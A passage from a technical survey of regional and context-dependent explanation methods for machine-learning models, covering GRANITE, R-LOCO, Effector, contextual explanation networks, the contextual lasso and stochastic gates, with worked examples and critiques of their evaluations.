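The paper proves that if both methods fill in missing features in the same way, the difference between their scores consists entirely of interactions. In regions where the methods agree, the features' effects therefore add up without interacting. REPID fits this scheme because an individual curve shows a feature's full effect, including its interactions, while the partial dependence curve shows the pure effect, without them.

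The paper's example is the model

f = 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄

X₁ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₄ is normal with mean X₃ and variance 1, so X₃ and X₄ are correlated.

Averaged over both values of X₂, X₁ has no effect, so its pure effect is 0. Its full effect is 3x₁x₂. When both features equal 1, one method therefore gives X₁ a score of 0 and the other gives it 3. The same gap arises for X₂, and the total disagreement over the population is 9 + 9 = 18. Splitting on X₂ reduces it to zero. Where X₂ is 1, both methods give X₁ an effect of 3x₁, and where X₂ is −1, both give −3x₁. Splitting X₁ at 0 would reduce the disagreement only to about 6.5, so the algorithm splits on X₂.

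The choice of how to fill in missing features causes another disagreement. Marginal masking gives X₄ a pure effect of 2x₄. Conditional masking adds the expected value of X₃ given X₄, because X₃ is more likely to be 1 when X₄ is high. For x₄ = 1, marginal masking gives a score of 2 and conditional masking gives about 2.76. For x₃ = 1, the scores are further apart, at 1 and 3. Splitting on X₃ removes both gaps, since X₃ is then constant within each region and X₄ provides no further information about it. Resolving this disagreement as well as the earlier one requires splitting on both X₂ and X₃, which makes four regions.

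A feature that defines the regions has no importance inside them, so X₂ gets a score of 0 in both of its regions even though it reverses the effect of X₁. Regional scores also compare each case with its own region instead of the whole population. A case with x₄ = 1 gets a score of 2 for X₄ in the population, but 0 where X₃ is 1, because the average of X₄ there is 1, and 4 where X₃ is −1. A feature's score may therefore differ between a global and a regional report even if its slope is the same everywhere.

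#### How the search avoids too many regions

Explanation methods agree almost automatically in small regions. In a region with only one case, there is nothing to compare the case with, so every method gives every feature a score of 0. Low disagreement is therefore informative only if the regions are reasonably large and few. To keep them that way, GRANITE requires at least 20 cases per region by default, has the analyst limit the depth of the tree, and adds a fixed penalty to the objective for each region. It considers up to 39 cut points per feature, grows the tree to its limits, and then works backwards, undoing every split whose benefit is smaller than the penalty for the regions it added. Because it prunes after growing the tree, GRANITE has a better chance than REPID of finding two splits that help only in combination, although it still chooses them one at a time.

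The calculation requires the model's prediction for every combination of one case's value for a feature with another case's values for the remaining features. With 1,000 cases and ten features, that is 10 million predictions. In the researchers' tests on artificial models, this step took less than ten seconds even with 30 features. However, memory use grows with the square of the number of cases, so they usually select regions using 1,000 to 2,000 cases.

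#### Results on bicycle rentals

The main test uses about 17,000 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, with ten features such as the hour, the temperature and whether the day is a working day. A model of boosted trees predicted rentals with a typical error of 43, compared with a standard deviation of 181. GRANITE found three regions, defined by working day and hour. Early on working days, all the curves are flat, meaning no feature changes the prediction much. The average curves for the whole dataset did not show this.

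The researchers learned the regions from training data, then measured how much disagreement remained on test data. The table shows their averages over five runs with boosted trees. A depth of 1 allows two regions, a depth of 2 allows four, and a depth of 3 allows eight.

| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual curves and partial dependence | 30% | 12% | 4% |
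| Permutation importance with and without interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Effect curves with conditional and marginal masking | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Permutation importance with conditional and marginal masking | 26% | 6% | 3% |

Neural networks and random forests gave similar figures. For individual curves and partial dependence, the remaining disagreement was 26%, 10% and 3% for neural networks and 30%, 11% and 4% for random forests. One split removes most of the disagreement for all three models. Reducing it from 12% to 4% can double the number of regions, and eight regions with ten features mean 80 curves.

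The regions in the table differ by row. Minimising the disagreement between individual curves and partial dependence gave splits on working day and hour, while minimising the disagreement between conditional and marginal curves gave splits on hour and temperature. Two analysts with different aims can therefore divide the same model's inputs differently without either making a mistake, so they should say which disagreement they minimised.

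Ordinary permutation importance ranks the working-day feature second among all features. The conditional version gives it no importance, because the day of the week and the holiday indicator together determine whether a day is a working day. Within suitable regions, both versions give it no importance, even though it helps define those regions.

GRANITE can also be set to allow interactions between pairs of features and remove only more complex ones. With this setting, it split the bicycle data just once, by working day, and the explanation for each region included a two-dimensional plot of hour and temperature. The setting matters more for a simulated robot arm with eight joint angles, where eight regions with eight curves each would give the reader 64 plots. Allowing pairs reduced the regions to four. The researchers say that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, because a gradual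 change may require many regions.

### Averaging importance within clusters

Amoukou and Brunel use regions for a different purpose. They want to know which features matter for a particular prediction, but they measure importance by lost accuracy, as LOCO does for the whole population. Their method, R-LOCO, has five steps:

1. Train one model on all the features, and one further model without each feature.
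2. For each case and each feature, calculate how much worse the prediction becomes without that feature. With ten features, each case now has a list of ten losses.
3. Cluster the cases by these lists instead of by their original features.
4. Average the losses within each cluster. Every member receives these averages as its explanation.
5. Assign each new case to the cluster whose members are closest to it in the original features.

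The average in the fourth step is an ordinary LOCO score for a smaller population, so readers can interpret it as a rise in error. After training, explaining a new case is fast. On California housing data, training took 33.5 seconds and the explanations then took 0.03 seconds. Explanations took 20.7 seconds with Shapley values and 34.7 with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to artificial cases around it.

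The assignment of new cases to clusters looks like a weak point. As the researchers acknowledge, clusters of similar losses may not be compact in the original features. Their formula also sums the distances to all members of a cluster without dividing by the number of members, which favours small clusters.

#### Tests with known answers

The simplest test function uses six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

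f = X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is at most 0, and f = X₃ + X₄ otherwise

When X₆ is negative, leaving out X₁ raises the squared error by X₁², which averages 1/3. Leaving out X₂ causes the same average loss, and leaving out X₃ or X₄ causes none. When X₆ is positive, X₃ and X₄ have these losses instead, and X₁ and X₂ have none. Clustering cases by their losses can therefore recover the two groups without using the value of X₆. It has difficulty only when both active features are close to 0, since leaving out either one then causes little loss.

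The second function also has two sides with three active features each, some of them squared or under a square root. The third contains products of features, and its two switches create four regions with four active features each. For each case with k active features, the researchers counted how many of those features were among the k that a method ranked highest. They left the switches out of the count and averaged over 50 runs.

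| Method | Simplest function | Nonlinear function | Function with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO with the true regions supplied | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| R-LOCO with clusters from a tree | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| R-LOCO with clusters of the original features | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| LOCO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

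Each feature in these functions is active for half of the cases, so any fixed list scores 0.50, including LOCO's, which is the same for every case. Shapley values score lower than that on all three functions, partly because they compare each case with a population that includes cases on the other side of the switch. On the simplest function, R-LOCO also gives inactive features a smaller share of the total importance, averaging 2% per feature compared with 12% for Shapley values and LIME.

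Giving R-LOCO the true regions raises its score on the function with interactions from 0.67 to 0.94, so most of its errors there come from the clustering. A variant that clusters the original features scores 0.89 on the simplest function, so most of the improvement over Shapley values comes from averaging within groups of any sensible kind. The variant most similar to REPID and GADGET, which forms its groups with a tree, is no better than a fixed list on the function with interactions.

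The researchers also trained a small decision tree to describe R-LOCO's clusters for the simplest function. The tree correctly splits first on X₆ at almost exactly 0. But the published tree then gives most of the cases above 0 the same label as the cases below 0, so it does not describe the two sides accurately. People reading R-LOCO's explanations may therefore know which features matter for a person without knowing which rule places that person in a group.

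#### Do the test functions favour regional methods?

All three functions consist of separate formulas joined at sharp boundaries. R-LOCO is designed to find this structure, and a theorem in the paper depends on it. By that theorem, if a cluster lies entirely within one true region, the scores of features that do not define the boundaries depend only on that region's formula. The scoring also favors R-LOCO, because it counts a feature as important for a case only if the feature appears in the active formula. This is the researchers' own standard for a good local explanation, so Shapley values lose points for measuring something else.

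Many models have no such regions. If f = z·x₁ + (1 − z)·x₂ and z varies smoothly from 0 to 1, both features are active for almost everybody and only their weights change, so the test would have no inactive features to detect. Amoukou and Brunel advise caution in extending their results to such models, because it is hard to define a correct explanation for them.

The comparison also leaves out the most relevant competitors. FD-Trees appear only in the experiments on real data, and REPID and GADGET do not appear. A method that splits on one feature at a time should do well on the simplest function, where a single split on X₆ separates the two formulas. The figures are good evidence that grouping helps when a model really has regions, and that Shapley values do not identify the active formula, but they provide little evidence on whether R-LOCO is the best way to find the groups.

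#### Masking tests on real data

For real data, nobody knows the correct explanation. The researchers therefore trained boosted trees on the Diabetes and California housing datasets, set the features that each method ranked most important for each case to zero, and measured how much the model's error rose. They repeated this with the features ranked least important, where the error should rise only slightly if the method is good.

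On the diabetes data, R-LOCO performed best and FD-Trees came second. On the housing data, R-LOCO was best at identifying the top three features, while FD-Trees were slightly better at identifying features beyond the top three. R-LOCO was again better at identifying unimportant features. Averaging Shapley values within clusters did not improve on ordinary Shapley values, which suggests that the accuracy lost when each feature is left out is a more useful basis for clustering.

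These results matter more than those from artificial data because the features are correlated and the researchers did not build regions into the data. The test still favours R-LOCO to some extent, because it measures lost accuracy, which R-LOCO also uses to rank features. Setting a feature to zero can also create impossible cases, such as a Californian house at a latitude of 0, unless the analyst centres the data first.

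#### A function that R-LOCO cannot separate

Amoukou and Brunel give a simple function on which their method fails:

f = X₂ · sign(X₁)

The effect of X₂ is positive when X₁ is positive and negative when X₁ is negative. Without X₁, the best prediction is 0 because both signs are equally likely, and without X₂ it is also 0. Leaving out either feature therefore raises the squared error by X₂² whether X₁ is positive or negative, so the clustering cannot separate the two groups. The average loss is correct for both groups, but it does not show that the effect changes direction.

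They suggest adding the signed difference between the two predictions, with and without the feature, to each case's list. Contrary to their claim, this does not make the two sides easy to distinguish, because the signed difference equals f for both features and so depends only on the prediction. A case with X₁ below 0 and X₂ = 0.5 has a prediction of −0.5, and so does a case with X₁ above 0 and X₂ = −0.5. Their lists are identical even with the signed difference added, since it separates positive predictions from negative ones instead of the two sides of X₁. REPID handles this function easily because the individual curves for X₂ have slopes of 1 and −1, and a split at X₁ = 0 separates them completely.

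### Measuring how much the regional curves capture

A set of regional plots can look convincing while leaving out much of what a model does. Effector, the software package by Gkolemis and colleagues, measures how much the plots capture by using their curves as a simple model. To predict a case, it takes the value from each feature's curve that corresponds to the case, using the curve for the case's region where there is one, and adds these values. The explained variance is the share of the variation in the original model's predictions that these sums reproduce.

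Effector also gives each feature two scores in the units of the prediction. Importance is the spread of the feature's average curve, so a flat curve has an importance of 0. Heterogeneity is the spread of the individual effects around that average. A feature with high importance and low heterogeneity needs only one curve. A feature with a flat average curve and high heterogeneity looks unimportant in an ordinary ranking but is a candidate for splitting.

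In a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, the hour has an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96. Effector's search splits the hour's curve by working day, then splits the working days by year and the other days by temperature, which lowers the heterogeneity to 55. The split by temperature makes sense because leisure rides depend on warm weather, and the split by year reflects the growth of the service between 2011 and 2012.

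Even when a split lowers heterogeneity, Effector accepts the feature's regional curves only if they raise the explained variance by at least one percentage point beyond the level reached with the curves already accepted. The explained variance rises from 70.3% with one curve per feature to a final 90.2%. The table lists the decisions.

| Feature with a split curve | Gain on its own (points) | Gain when considered in sequence (points) | Decision |
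|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 18.7 | 18.7 | Accepted |
| Temperature | 2.4 | 1.1 | Accepted |
| Year | 2.6 | −0.6 | Rejected as redundant |
| Working day | 5.5 | −4.5 | Rejected as redundant |
| Humidity | 1.6 | 0.3 | Rejected as too small |
| Wind speed | 0.1 | 0.0 | Rejected as too small |

The rejection of the working-day split shows why the order matters. The interaction between working day and hour can appear in the curves for either feature, but including it in both counts it twice and makes the sum less accurate. Splitting every heterogeneous feature would therefore produce more plots but describe the model less accurately.

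Effector stores the individual effects after evaluating the model once, so the search for regions needs no further predictions and took a few milliseconds in a test with 10,000 cases and five features. Like REPID, it partitions the data separately for each feature. The curves for hour depend on working day, temperature and year, while those for temperature depend on hour, humidity and year. Separate partitions keep the number of plots down, but the reader has to look up a different region for each feature.

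GADGET, GRANITE and Effector all find that working days have a different daily pattern from other days, even though GRANITE's main model consists of boosted trees and Effector's is a neural network. Their agreement supports this finding about the bicycle data, but it is weaker evidence that regional methods work in general. The difference between a working day and a Sunday is unusually large and abrupt, and the dataset already contains a yes-or-no feature for working days.

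The explained variance measures agreement with the neural network, whose own predictions have a typical error of about 54 rentals. It can also be high even when a small group is described poorly. If a model follows a different rule in 1% of cases, that rule may account for very little of the total variance, and Effector would then reject the split that reveals it.

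## Linear models whose coefficients depend on context

Effector's regional curves reproduced 90.2% of the variation in a neural network's predictions, leaving about a tenth unexplained. Some researchers avoid this gap by predicting with a linear formula whose coefficients depend on the context, so that the model is its own explanation. Anyone who knows a person's context can look up the coefficients behind that person's prediction. But the analyst is limited to this kind of model and has to decide before training which inputs count as context.

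### Varying-coefficient models

Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced varying-coefficient models in 1993. An ordinary linear regression has one coefficient per feature for all cases. A varying-coefficient model replaces each coefficient with a function of the context z:

E[y | x, z] = β₀(z) + β₁(z)x₁ + … + βₚ(z)xₚ

An invented model predicts apartment prices in thousands of yuan per square metre. The features are the floor, x₁, and a renovation indicator, x₂, which is 1 for renovated apartments. The context, z, is the distance from the city centre in kilometres, and the coefficient functions are β₀(z) = 80 − 2z, β₁(z) = −0.5 + 0.05z and β₂(z) = 6 − 0.2z.

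| Distance | Intercept | Coefficient of floor | Coefficient of renovation | Price on floor 6, renovated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 80 | −0.5 | 6 | 83 |
| 10 km | 60 | 0 | 4 | 64 |
| 20 km | 40 | 0.5 | 2 | 45 |

A higher floor lowers the price in the centre, makes no difference at 10 kilometres and raises the price further out.

*Adding structure to generalized additive models, with applications in ecology* (2025) notes that a model with varying slopes usually also needs a separate effect of the context, which means letting the intercept vary too. Suppose prices fall with distance but the analyst keeps the intercept constant. The model can then capture the fall only through the coefficients of floor and renovation, which will seem to shrink with distance even if the real effects are the same everywhere.

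An apartment's coefficients cannot be determined from that apartment alone. A price of 64 on floor 6 fits 60 + 0 × 6 + 4, but also 50 + 2 × 6 + 2. Yao and colleagues point out that estimating separate parameters for each case requires a further assumption, such as smoothness or sparsity. Smoothness means that apartments at similar distances have similar coefficients. An analyst can then estimate the coefficients at 10 kilometres from all the apartments at about that distance, giving the most weight to those closest to 10 kilometres.

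This works well for one or two context variables. With 15,000 cases spread evenly over the context, a window covering a tenth of each variable's range contains on average 1,500 cases for one variable, 150 for two, and 0.15 for five. Contexts with more variables therefore need a different way of sharing information between cases, such as a neural network.

### Contextual explanation networks

Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, extended the idea to complex contexts such as photographs and text. The encoder in their network reads the context and outputs the coefficients of a linear model, which then makes the prediction from a separate set of features that people can understand.

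An unrestricted encoder could produce a different, unstable model for every case. To prevent this, the researchers have the network learn a dictionary, which is a fixed list of K linear models shared by all cases. A penalty keeps each of them sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero. For a given context, the encoder outputs K attention weights α, which are at least zero and add up to 1, and the coefficients are the weighted average of the dictionary's models:

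θ(z) = α₁(z)θ₁ + … + α_K(z)θ_K

With K = 1, this is an ordinary linear model. A large dictionary makes the network about as flexible as other deep networks. Training adjusts the encoder and dictionary together to make predictions as accurate as possible.

The researchers tested the method on poverty in Uganda. Each case is a cluster of households, and the task is to predict whether it lies below the poverty line. Satellite images of the area are the context, and the features are 65 variables from a household survey. There were only 500 clusters for training and 142 for testing, so they used an existing image network, trained to predict how brightly an area is lit at night, without changing it. Their encoder converts that network's output into attention over 16 linear models.

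| Model | Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Images | 62.5% | 0.681 |
| Logistic regression | Survey | 75.7% | 0.822 |
| Small neural network | Both | 77.4% | 0.787 |
| Mixture of experts | Both | 77.9% | 0.854 |
| Contextual explanation network | Both | 81.5% | 0.842 |

The mixture of experts uses the same kind of dictionary but averages the models' predictions instead of their coefficients. It has the higher AUC, but its accuracy is 3.6 points lower, a difference of about five of the 142 test clusters. The advantage over logistic regression on the survey alone is larger, which supports the idea that different areas need different coefficients.

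The encoder nearly always selected one of just two models, and it tended to use the first for urban areas and the second for rural ones. The two models gave quite different weights to the reliability of the water source and the share of houses with walls of unburnt brick. The result resembles a regional explanation with two regions, except that no short rule describes the boundary. Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge that the step from context to coefficients remains uninterpretable.

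Reading the coefficients also exposed a mistake in another of their datasets, the records of 9,105 hospital patients. In a chart of the coefficients behind predicted survival, the researchers noticed a variable that directly recorded death in hospital. They had included it by accident, and they removed it.

### When the context alone predicts the outcome

Al-Shedivat and colleagues also found a way their method can fail. Suppose satellite images alone could distinguish poor areas from the rest. The encoder could then assign every poor cluster a linear model that predicts poverty for practically any survey answers, and every other cluster a model that predicts the opposite. The predictions would be accurate and the coefficients might look plausible, but the survey answers would have no influence. The risk is greatest when the encoder is powerful and the features repeat information in the context.

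High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the linear model uses its features to make predictions. On the MNIST handwritten digits, for instance, the context was the full image and the features came from the same image. The network's error was 0.73% or 0.76%, depending on the features, compared with 0.75% for an ordinary image network. An encoder that ignored the features could have achieved about the same error.

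#### The entropy penalty

The remedy is to discourage coefficients that reveal the outcome by themselves. Let H(Y | θ) be the entropy of the outcome given the chosen coefficients, which measures in bits how uncertain the outcome remains to someone who knows only those coefficients. With two classes, H is 0 if each linear model is used for only one class, and 1 if both classes are equally common among the cases each model is used for. The researchers add a term to the training objective that rewards a high H. Since the objective also rewards accuracy, the network has to get the missing information about the outcome from the features.

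The paper illustrates this with points in a plane. The two coordinates are the features, and the context alone identifies each point's class. The dictionary contains two linear models. With the penalty, each model is used for points of both classes, and its boundary separates them. If the penalty is removed, each model is used for only one class, and its boundary can lie anywhere that keeps all those points on the correct side.

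To estimate H, Al-Shedivat and colleagues keep a case's coefficients fixed, replace its features with other values, and average the resulting predictions. In the later version of the paper, they draw the replacement values from cases with the same context. In the illustration, all such cases belong to one class, so any accurate model gives them the same prediction and the estimate is zero even when the boundary is meaningful. An earlier version avoids this problem by drawing the values from all the cases in a training batch.

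#### A bound on what the features contribute

The paper also gives a lower limit on how much accuracy the features add to the coefficients. Let ε be the network's error rate and C the number of classes. Then

contribution ≥ (H(Y | θ) − 1) / log₂C − ε

The proof uses Fano's inequality, which implies that nobody can reliably guess an outcome that remains uncertain. If H is high, guesses based on the coefficients alone must often be wrong, so an accurate network must use the features.

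For two classes, log₂C is 1 and H cannot exceed 1, so the bound is never above zero and is uninformative for the poverty task or any other yes-or-no outcome. With ten classes, H can reach 3.32 bits, and the bound is positive if H exceeds 1 + 3.32ε. For a network with a 1% error rate, this requires an entropy of at least 1.04 bits.

In the poverty task, the researchers estimated an entropy of about 0.77 bits for the urban model and 0.72 for the rural one, and they took these high values as grounds for confidence in the explanations. But these values correspond to class splits of about 77% to 23% and 80% to 20%, respectively. If the estimates are accurate, guessing the more common class for whichever model the encoder chose would be right for 77% to 80% of clusters. The full network was right for 81.5%, so by this measure the survey answers added only a few percentage points of accuracy.

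Measuring the features' contribution directly is more informative than the bound. On two other datasets, the researchers compared the error with and without the features. Even without the penalty, the features reduced the error by 10% to 20% for handwritten digits and by 40% to 60% for film reviews. A stronger penalty increased their contribution, and accuracy suffered only when the penalty was very large. These results are encouraging because the features in both datasets come from the context itself, which is when the failure is most likely. But the contribution differed considerably between the two datasets, so an analyst needs to measure it for each new one.

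### The contextual lasso

Averaging sparse models does not produce a sparse model. If one dictionary entry has the coefficients (2, 0) and another has (0, −1), attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give (1.5, −0.25), which has no zeros. Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023), in *The Contextual Lasso*, make this criticism of contextual explanation networks and offer a method that controls the number of features in the final model.

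The ordinary lasso is a linear regression that limits the sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients. The limit forces weak coefficients to exactly zero, which removes their features from the model for everybody. The contextual lasso applies the limit to the average over all n cases:

(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ |βⱼ(zᵢ)| ≤ λ

A neural network turns each case's context into initial coefficients, which are usually all nonzero. A projection step then replaces them with the closest set that meets the limit. It finds a single threshold for all cases, sets coefficients smaller than the threshold in magnitude to zero, and moves the rest towards zero by that amount.

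Suppose there are two cases with different contexts, three features and a limit of λ = 3. The absolute values of the coefficients can then total at most 6 across both cases.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum of absolute sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A, before | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Context A, after | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Context B, before | 0.5 | −3 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Context B, after | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

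The three largest coefficients have absolute sizes of 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 9. This exceeds the limit by 3, so each shrinks by 1. The other coefficients are all smaller than 1 in absolute size, so they become zero. The threshold of 1 is the same in every context, but the network's initial coefficients differ, so different coefficients become zero in different contexts.

Sharing the limit lets some contexts use more features than others. If each context had its own limit of 3, context A's coefficients would be 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and context B would keep all three features. The threshold stays fixed after training, so a new case whose initial coefficients are all below it uses no features, and its prediction comes from the intercept, which also depends on the context.

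The projection also makes the remaining coefficients too small, such as 3 instead of 4 in the example. To correct this, Thompson and colleagues train a second network that uses the same features in each context but without the limit, then mix the two sets of coefficients in whatever proportion predicts best on separate data. In simulations, this hardly changed prediction accuracy but improved feature selection in large samples.

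#### House prices in Beijing

For apartment sales in Beijing, the context is longitude and latitude, and the outcome is the price per square metre. The five features are the floor, the renovation condition, whether there is an elevator, and the numbers of living rooms and bathrooms. Maps show the coefficients, with grey points where a coefficient is zero.

Renovation raises the price everywhere, but most in the inner city, where buildings are older. A higher floor lowers the price in the inner city and is mostly irrelevant elsewhere. The elevator coefficient is zero throughout the inner city. Thompson and colleagues explain that the older buildings there typically have no elevator, which also makes the upper floors less attractive.

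The data contain few inner-city apartments with an elevator, so a zero there on the elevator map doesn't mean that buyers would not pay for one. The researchers also required the coefficients of elevator and renovation to be at least zero, because neither should reduce a price. The projection that enforces this turns any negative value into zero, so readers cannot tell an area with no measurable effect from one where the unrestricted estimate was negative.

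#### Accuracy and number of features

The table gives each method's prediction error as a share of the error of a model with no features or context, averaged over ten random splits of the data. The average number of features used is in brackets.

| Dataset | Features available | Contextual lasso | Same network without the limit | Ordinary lasso | Deep neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing house prices | 5 | 0.498 (2.9) | 0.505 (5) | 0.892 (5) | 0.515 (5) |
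| Household energy use | 25 | 0.356 (2.8) | 0.387 (25) | 0.690 (11.6) | 0.433 (25) |
| Parkinson's disease | 16 | 0.113 (1.6) | not reported | 0.885 (3.1) | 0.367 (16) |
| Popularity of news articles | 51 | 0.906 (12.6) | 0.906 (51) | 0.914 (22.4) | 0.903 (51) |

The energy data come from a house in Belgium. The features are the temperature and humidity in its rooms and the local weather, and the context is the month, the day of the week, the hour and whether it is a weekend. Between 10 pm and 6 am, the typical model contains no features and predicts consumption from the time of day alone, probably because little happens in the house. The number of active features rises during the day and peaks around lunch and dinner.

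The Parkinson's result deserves the least trust, although it looks like the strongest. The task is to use 16 characteristics of a patient's voice to predict how far the disease has progressed, with age and sex as the context. The 5,875 recordings come from only 42 patients, and the researchers split the recordings at random, so the same patients can appear in both the training and the test data. Age and sex nearly identify a person in such a small group. The network could have learned each patient's typical score from the context and made little use of the voice, which would explain how it achieved such a low error with an average of 1.6 features. Al-Shedivat and colleagues described this failure, and the contextual lasso has no penalty against it. Testing the network on new patients would show whether this happened.

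The same doubt applies to the plots of individual features. One measure of noise in the voice has no effect for women aged 70, a curved effect at 75 and a stronger one at 80. There were 42 patients in all, so each curve depends on very few women.

For news articles, the context is the category, such as business or entertainment. All the methods predict about equally well, but the contextual lasso has the advantage of using fewer features.

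#### Tests with known coefficients

Thompson and colleagues used simulations to check whether the method found the right features. The simulations had 10 or 50 features, two or five context variables, and between 100 and 100,000 cases. Each feature mattered only within a certain distance of a point in the context space, so that about 10% of the features were relevant in a typical context.

The contextual lasso predicted about as well as most of its competitors when there were few cases, and best when there were many. As the number of cases grew, it eventually selected the correct features in each context. The same network without the limit predicted nearly as well in large samples but always used every feature. The ordinary lasso did better than the contextual lasso when the true coefficients did not vary with context.

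Two networks trained on the same small dataset can select different features because their random starting values differ. With 10,000 cases, this disagreement almost disappeared, even with 50 features and five context variables. Three of the four real datasets have more than 10,000 cases.

These simulations suit the method because the outcome is linear in the features and the context affects it only through the coefficients. A network would gain nothing by learning to predict from the context alone, so the tests cannot show whether it would do so on real data.

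### What the linear form costs

The linear form lost almost no accuracy on the four real datasets. The contextual lasso beat the deep network on three and was only 0.003 behind on the fourth. But the comparison doesn't include boosted trees, which many of the studies of regional methods used as their main model.

However accurate it is overall, a linear model misses curved effects and interactions between explanatory features. If the outcome depends on x² and x is symmetric around zero, the best linear coefficient is zero in every context, although x determines the outcome. Analysts can replace x with several curved functions of x and select them as a group, as Thompson and colleagues did for the voice measurements, but the reader then has to interpret a curve for every context instead of a number. The model can represent the product x₁x₂ only if one of the two features becomes a context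 variable.

Coefficients are not always identifiable either. If every apartment in an area has an elevator, raising the elevator's coefficient by 5 and lowering the intercept by 5 leaves every prediction unchanged. The penalty and the neighbouring areas then determine the value on the map. Thompson and colleagues add that their method, like the ordinary lasso, may pick one feature from a highly correlated group. They also have no theory yet of how close the estimated coefficients are to the true ones, so the maps lack the confidence intervals that are available for global scores.

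Comparing the coefficients of different features requires care with units. The software for the contextual lasso standardises the features for training but reports the coefficients in the original units. A coefficient per floor and a coefficient for having an elevator are on different scales, so the feature with the larger coefficient is not necessarily more important.

### Choosing which inputs are context

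Thompson and colleagues say there are no definitive rules for dividing the inputs into explanatory features and context. They recommend treating an input as an explanatory feature if its exact effect is of interest, and as context if its effect is secondary or it probably changes the effects of other inputs. Al-Shedivat and colleagues add that the explanatory features should predict the outcome well within every context.

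The choice determines what the explanation can show. In the ALDH2 example, the genotype's coefficient would show how strongly the genotype is associated with cancer at each level of drinking. The association between alcohol and cancer among people without the variant would be in the intercept, which the reader might never look at.

Using the same inputs as both context and features avoids the choice but changes the meaning of the coefficients. Suppose a model predicts x·β(x) and has learned β(x) = x. At x = 3, the coefficient is 3, but the prediction, x², rises at a rate of 6 because changing x also changes the coefficient. Al-Shedivat and colleagues used the same 50 variables as context and features for the hospital data. Their coefficients correctly show how the network calculated each prediction, but not how the prediction would change if one of the patient's measurements changed.

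Tree-structured varying-coefficient models choose how to divide the data during training. *A tool to determine the degrees of freedom* (2026) describes an algorithm that starts with one constant coefficient per feature. At each step, it splits one coefficient in two at some value of another input, so that a feature might have one coefficient up to age 60 and another above. Any input can modify the coefficients of the others, and each coefficient has its own small tree that a reader can follow. This flexibility adds degrees of freedom, which are hard to count because the algorithm tries many splits before it keeps one.

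*Fitting sparse high-dimensional varying-coefficient models with Bayesian regression tree ensembles* (2025) keeps a fixed list of context variables but learns which of them affect each coefficient. Its method, sparseVCBART, represents each coefficient as a sum of many trees and favours trees that split on only a few variables. With enough data, it identifies both the features that matter and the context variables that change their effects. The contextual lasso uses a neural network, which does not indicate which of its seven context inputs changed a coefficient.

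### Learning the context from the data

Other recent methods learn which cases are similar instead of relying on a few chosen variables. *Distinguishing case-mix from context heterogeneity in prognostic regression model synthesis settings* (2026) addresses medical studies that enrol different kinds of patients and may differ in how the same characteristic predicts the outcome. An encoder places similar patients close together, and a weighted regression around each patient gives local coefficients. Training adjusts the encoder according to the results of these regressions. The paper applies the method to a trial of inhaled treatments for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and repeats the training from ten random starting points to check how much the results change.

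*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) uses a foundation model, a large network already trained on many datasets. The method, TICL³, first fits one sparse linear model for all cases, with the foundation model's outputs as targets. For each new case, it uses the foundation model to find similar rows in the data and fits a second sparse model to the first model's errors on those rows. The sum of the two is a single linear model, which makes the final prediction.

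TICL³ does not require dividing the inputs into features and context, and its coefficients fully account for the final calculation. But the foundation model uses the whole record to select similar rows, so two people of the same age in the same place can receive different coefficients. The coefficients therefore can't be plotted as a function of age or location, and the reader can't see why the foundation model selected those rows. In this respect, TICL's explanations are closer to local attributions than to the Beijing maps.

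## Gates that open and close features by context

The contextual lasso and the contextual explanation network both end in a linear formula, which cannot represent the product of two explanatory features unless one of them also serves as context. Sristi and colleagues first posted their method, conditional stochastic gates, in 2023. It also feeds the context to a network, but any kind of model can make the prediction. This hypernetwork produces one gate per feature, and the prediction model receives only the gated features. A later version adds weights to the gates.

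### How a gate works

A gate that can only be open or closed is difficult to train. Neural networks learn through small adjustments that reduce the error, and a switch with two positions doesn't allow small adjustments. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) solved this for gates that are the same for everybody. Its gates have an adjustable mean, to which training adds random noise before clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1. Sristi and colleagues make the mean depend on the context. Training then works as follows:

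1. The hypernetwork reads a case's context z and outputs a mean μⱼ(z) for each feature j.
2. The program draws noise εⱼ for each feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which stays the same throughout training.
3. The gate is sⱼ = max(0, min(1, μⱼ(z) + εⱼ)).
4. The prediction model receives the products sⱼxⱼ and makes a prediction.
5. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error plus the penalty λ Σⱼ Φ(μⱼ(z)/σ).

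Φ(a) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below a. Φ(μ/σ) is therefore the probability that the noisy gate is above 0, and the sum is the expected number of open gates. The analyst chooses λ, the penalty for each open gate. Sristi and colleagues tried seven values between 0.001 and 1 and kept the one that predicted best on held-out data. They mention this tuning as a limitation. After training, they leave out the noise, so the gate equals its mean.

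Suppose the mean is 0.3 and σ is 0.5. The gate is closed if the noise is below −0.3 (27% probability), fully open if the noise is above 0.7 (8%), and partly open otherwise. The penalty is λ × Φ(0.6), or 0.73λ. With λ = 0.1, this gate adds 0.073 to the quantity that training minimises. The table compares this gate with gates that have other means and the same noise level.

| Mean | Chance of being closed | Chance of being fully open | Average gate in training | Gate after training | Penalty |
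|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.98λ |
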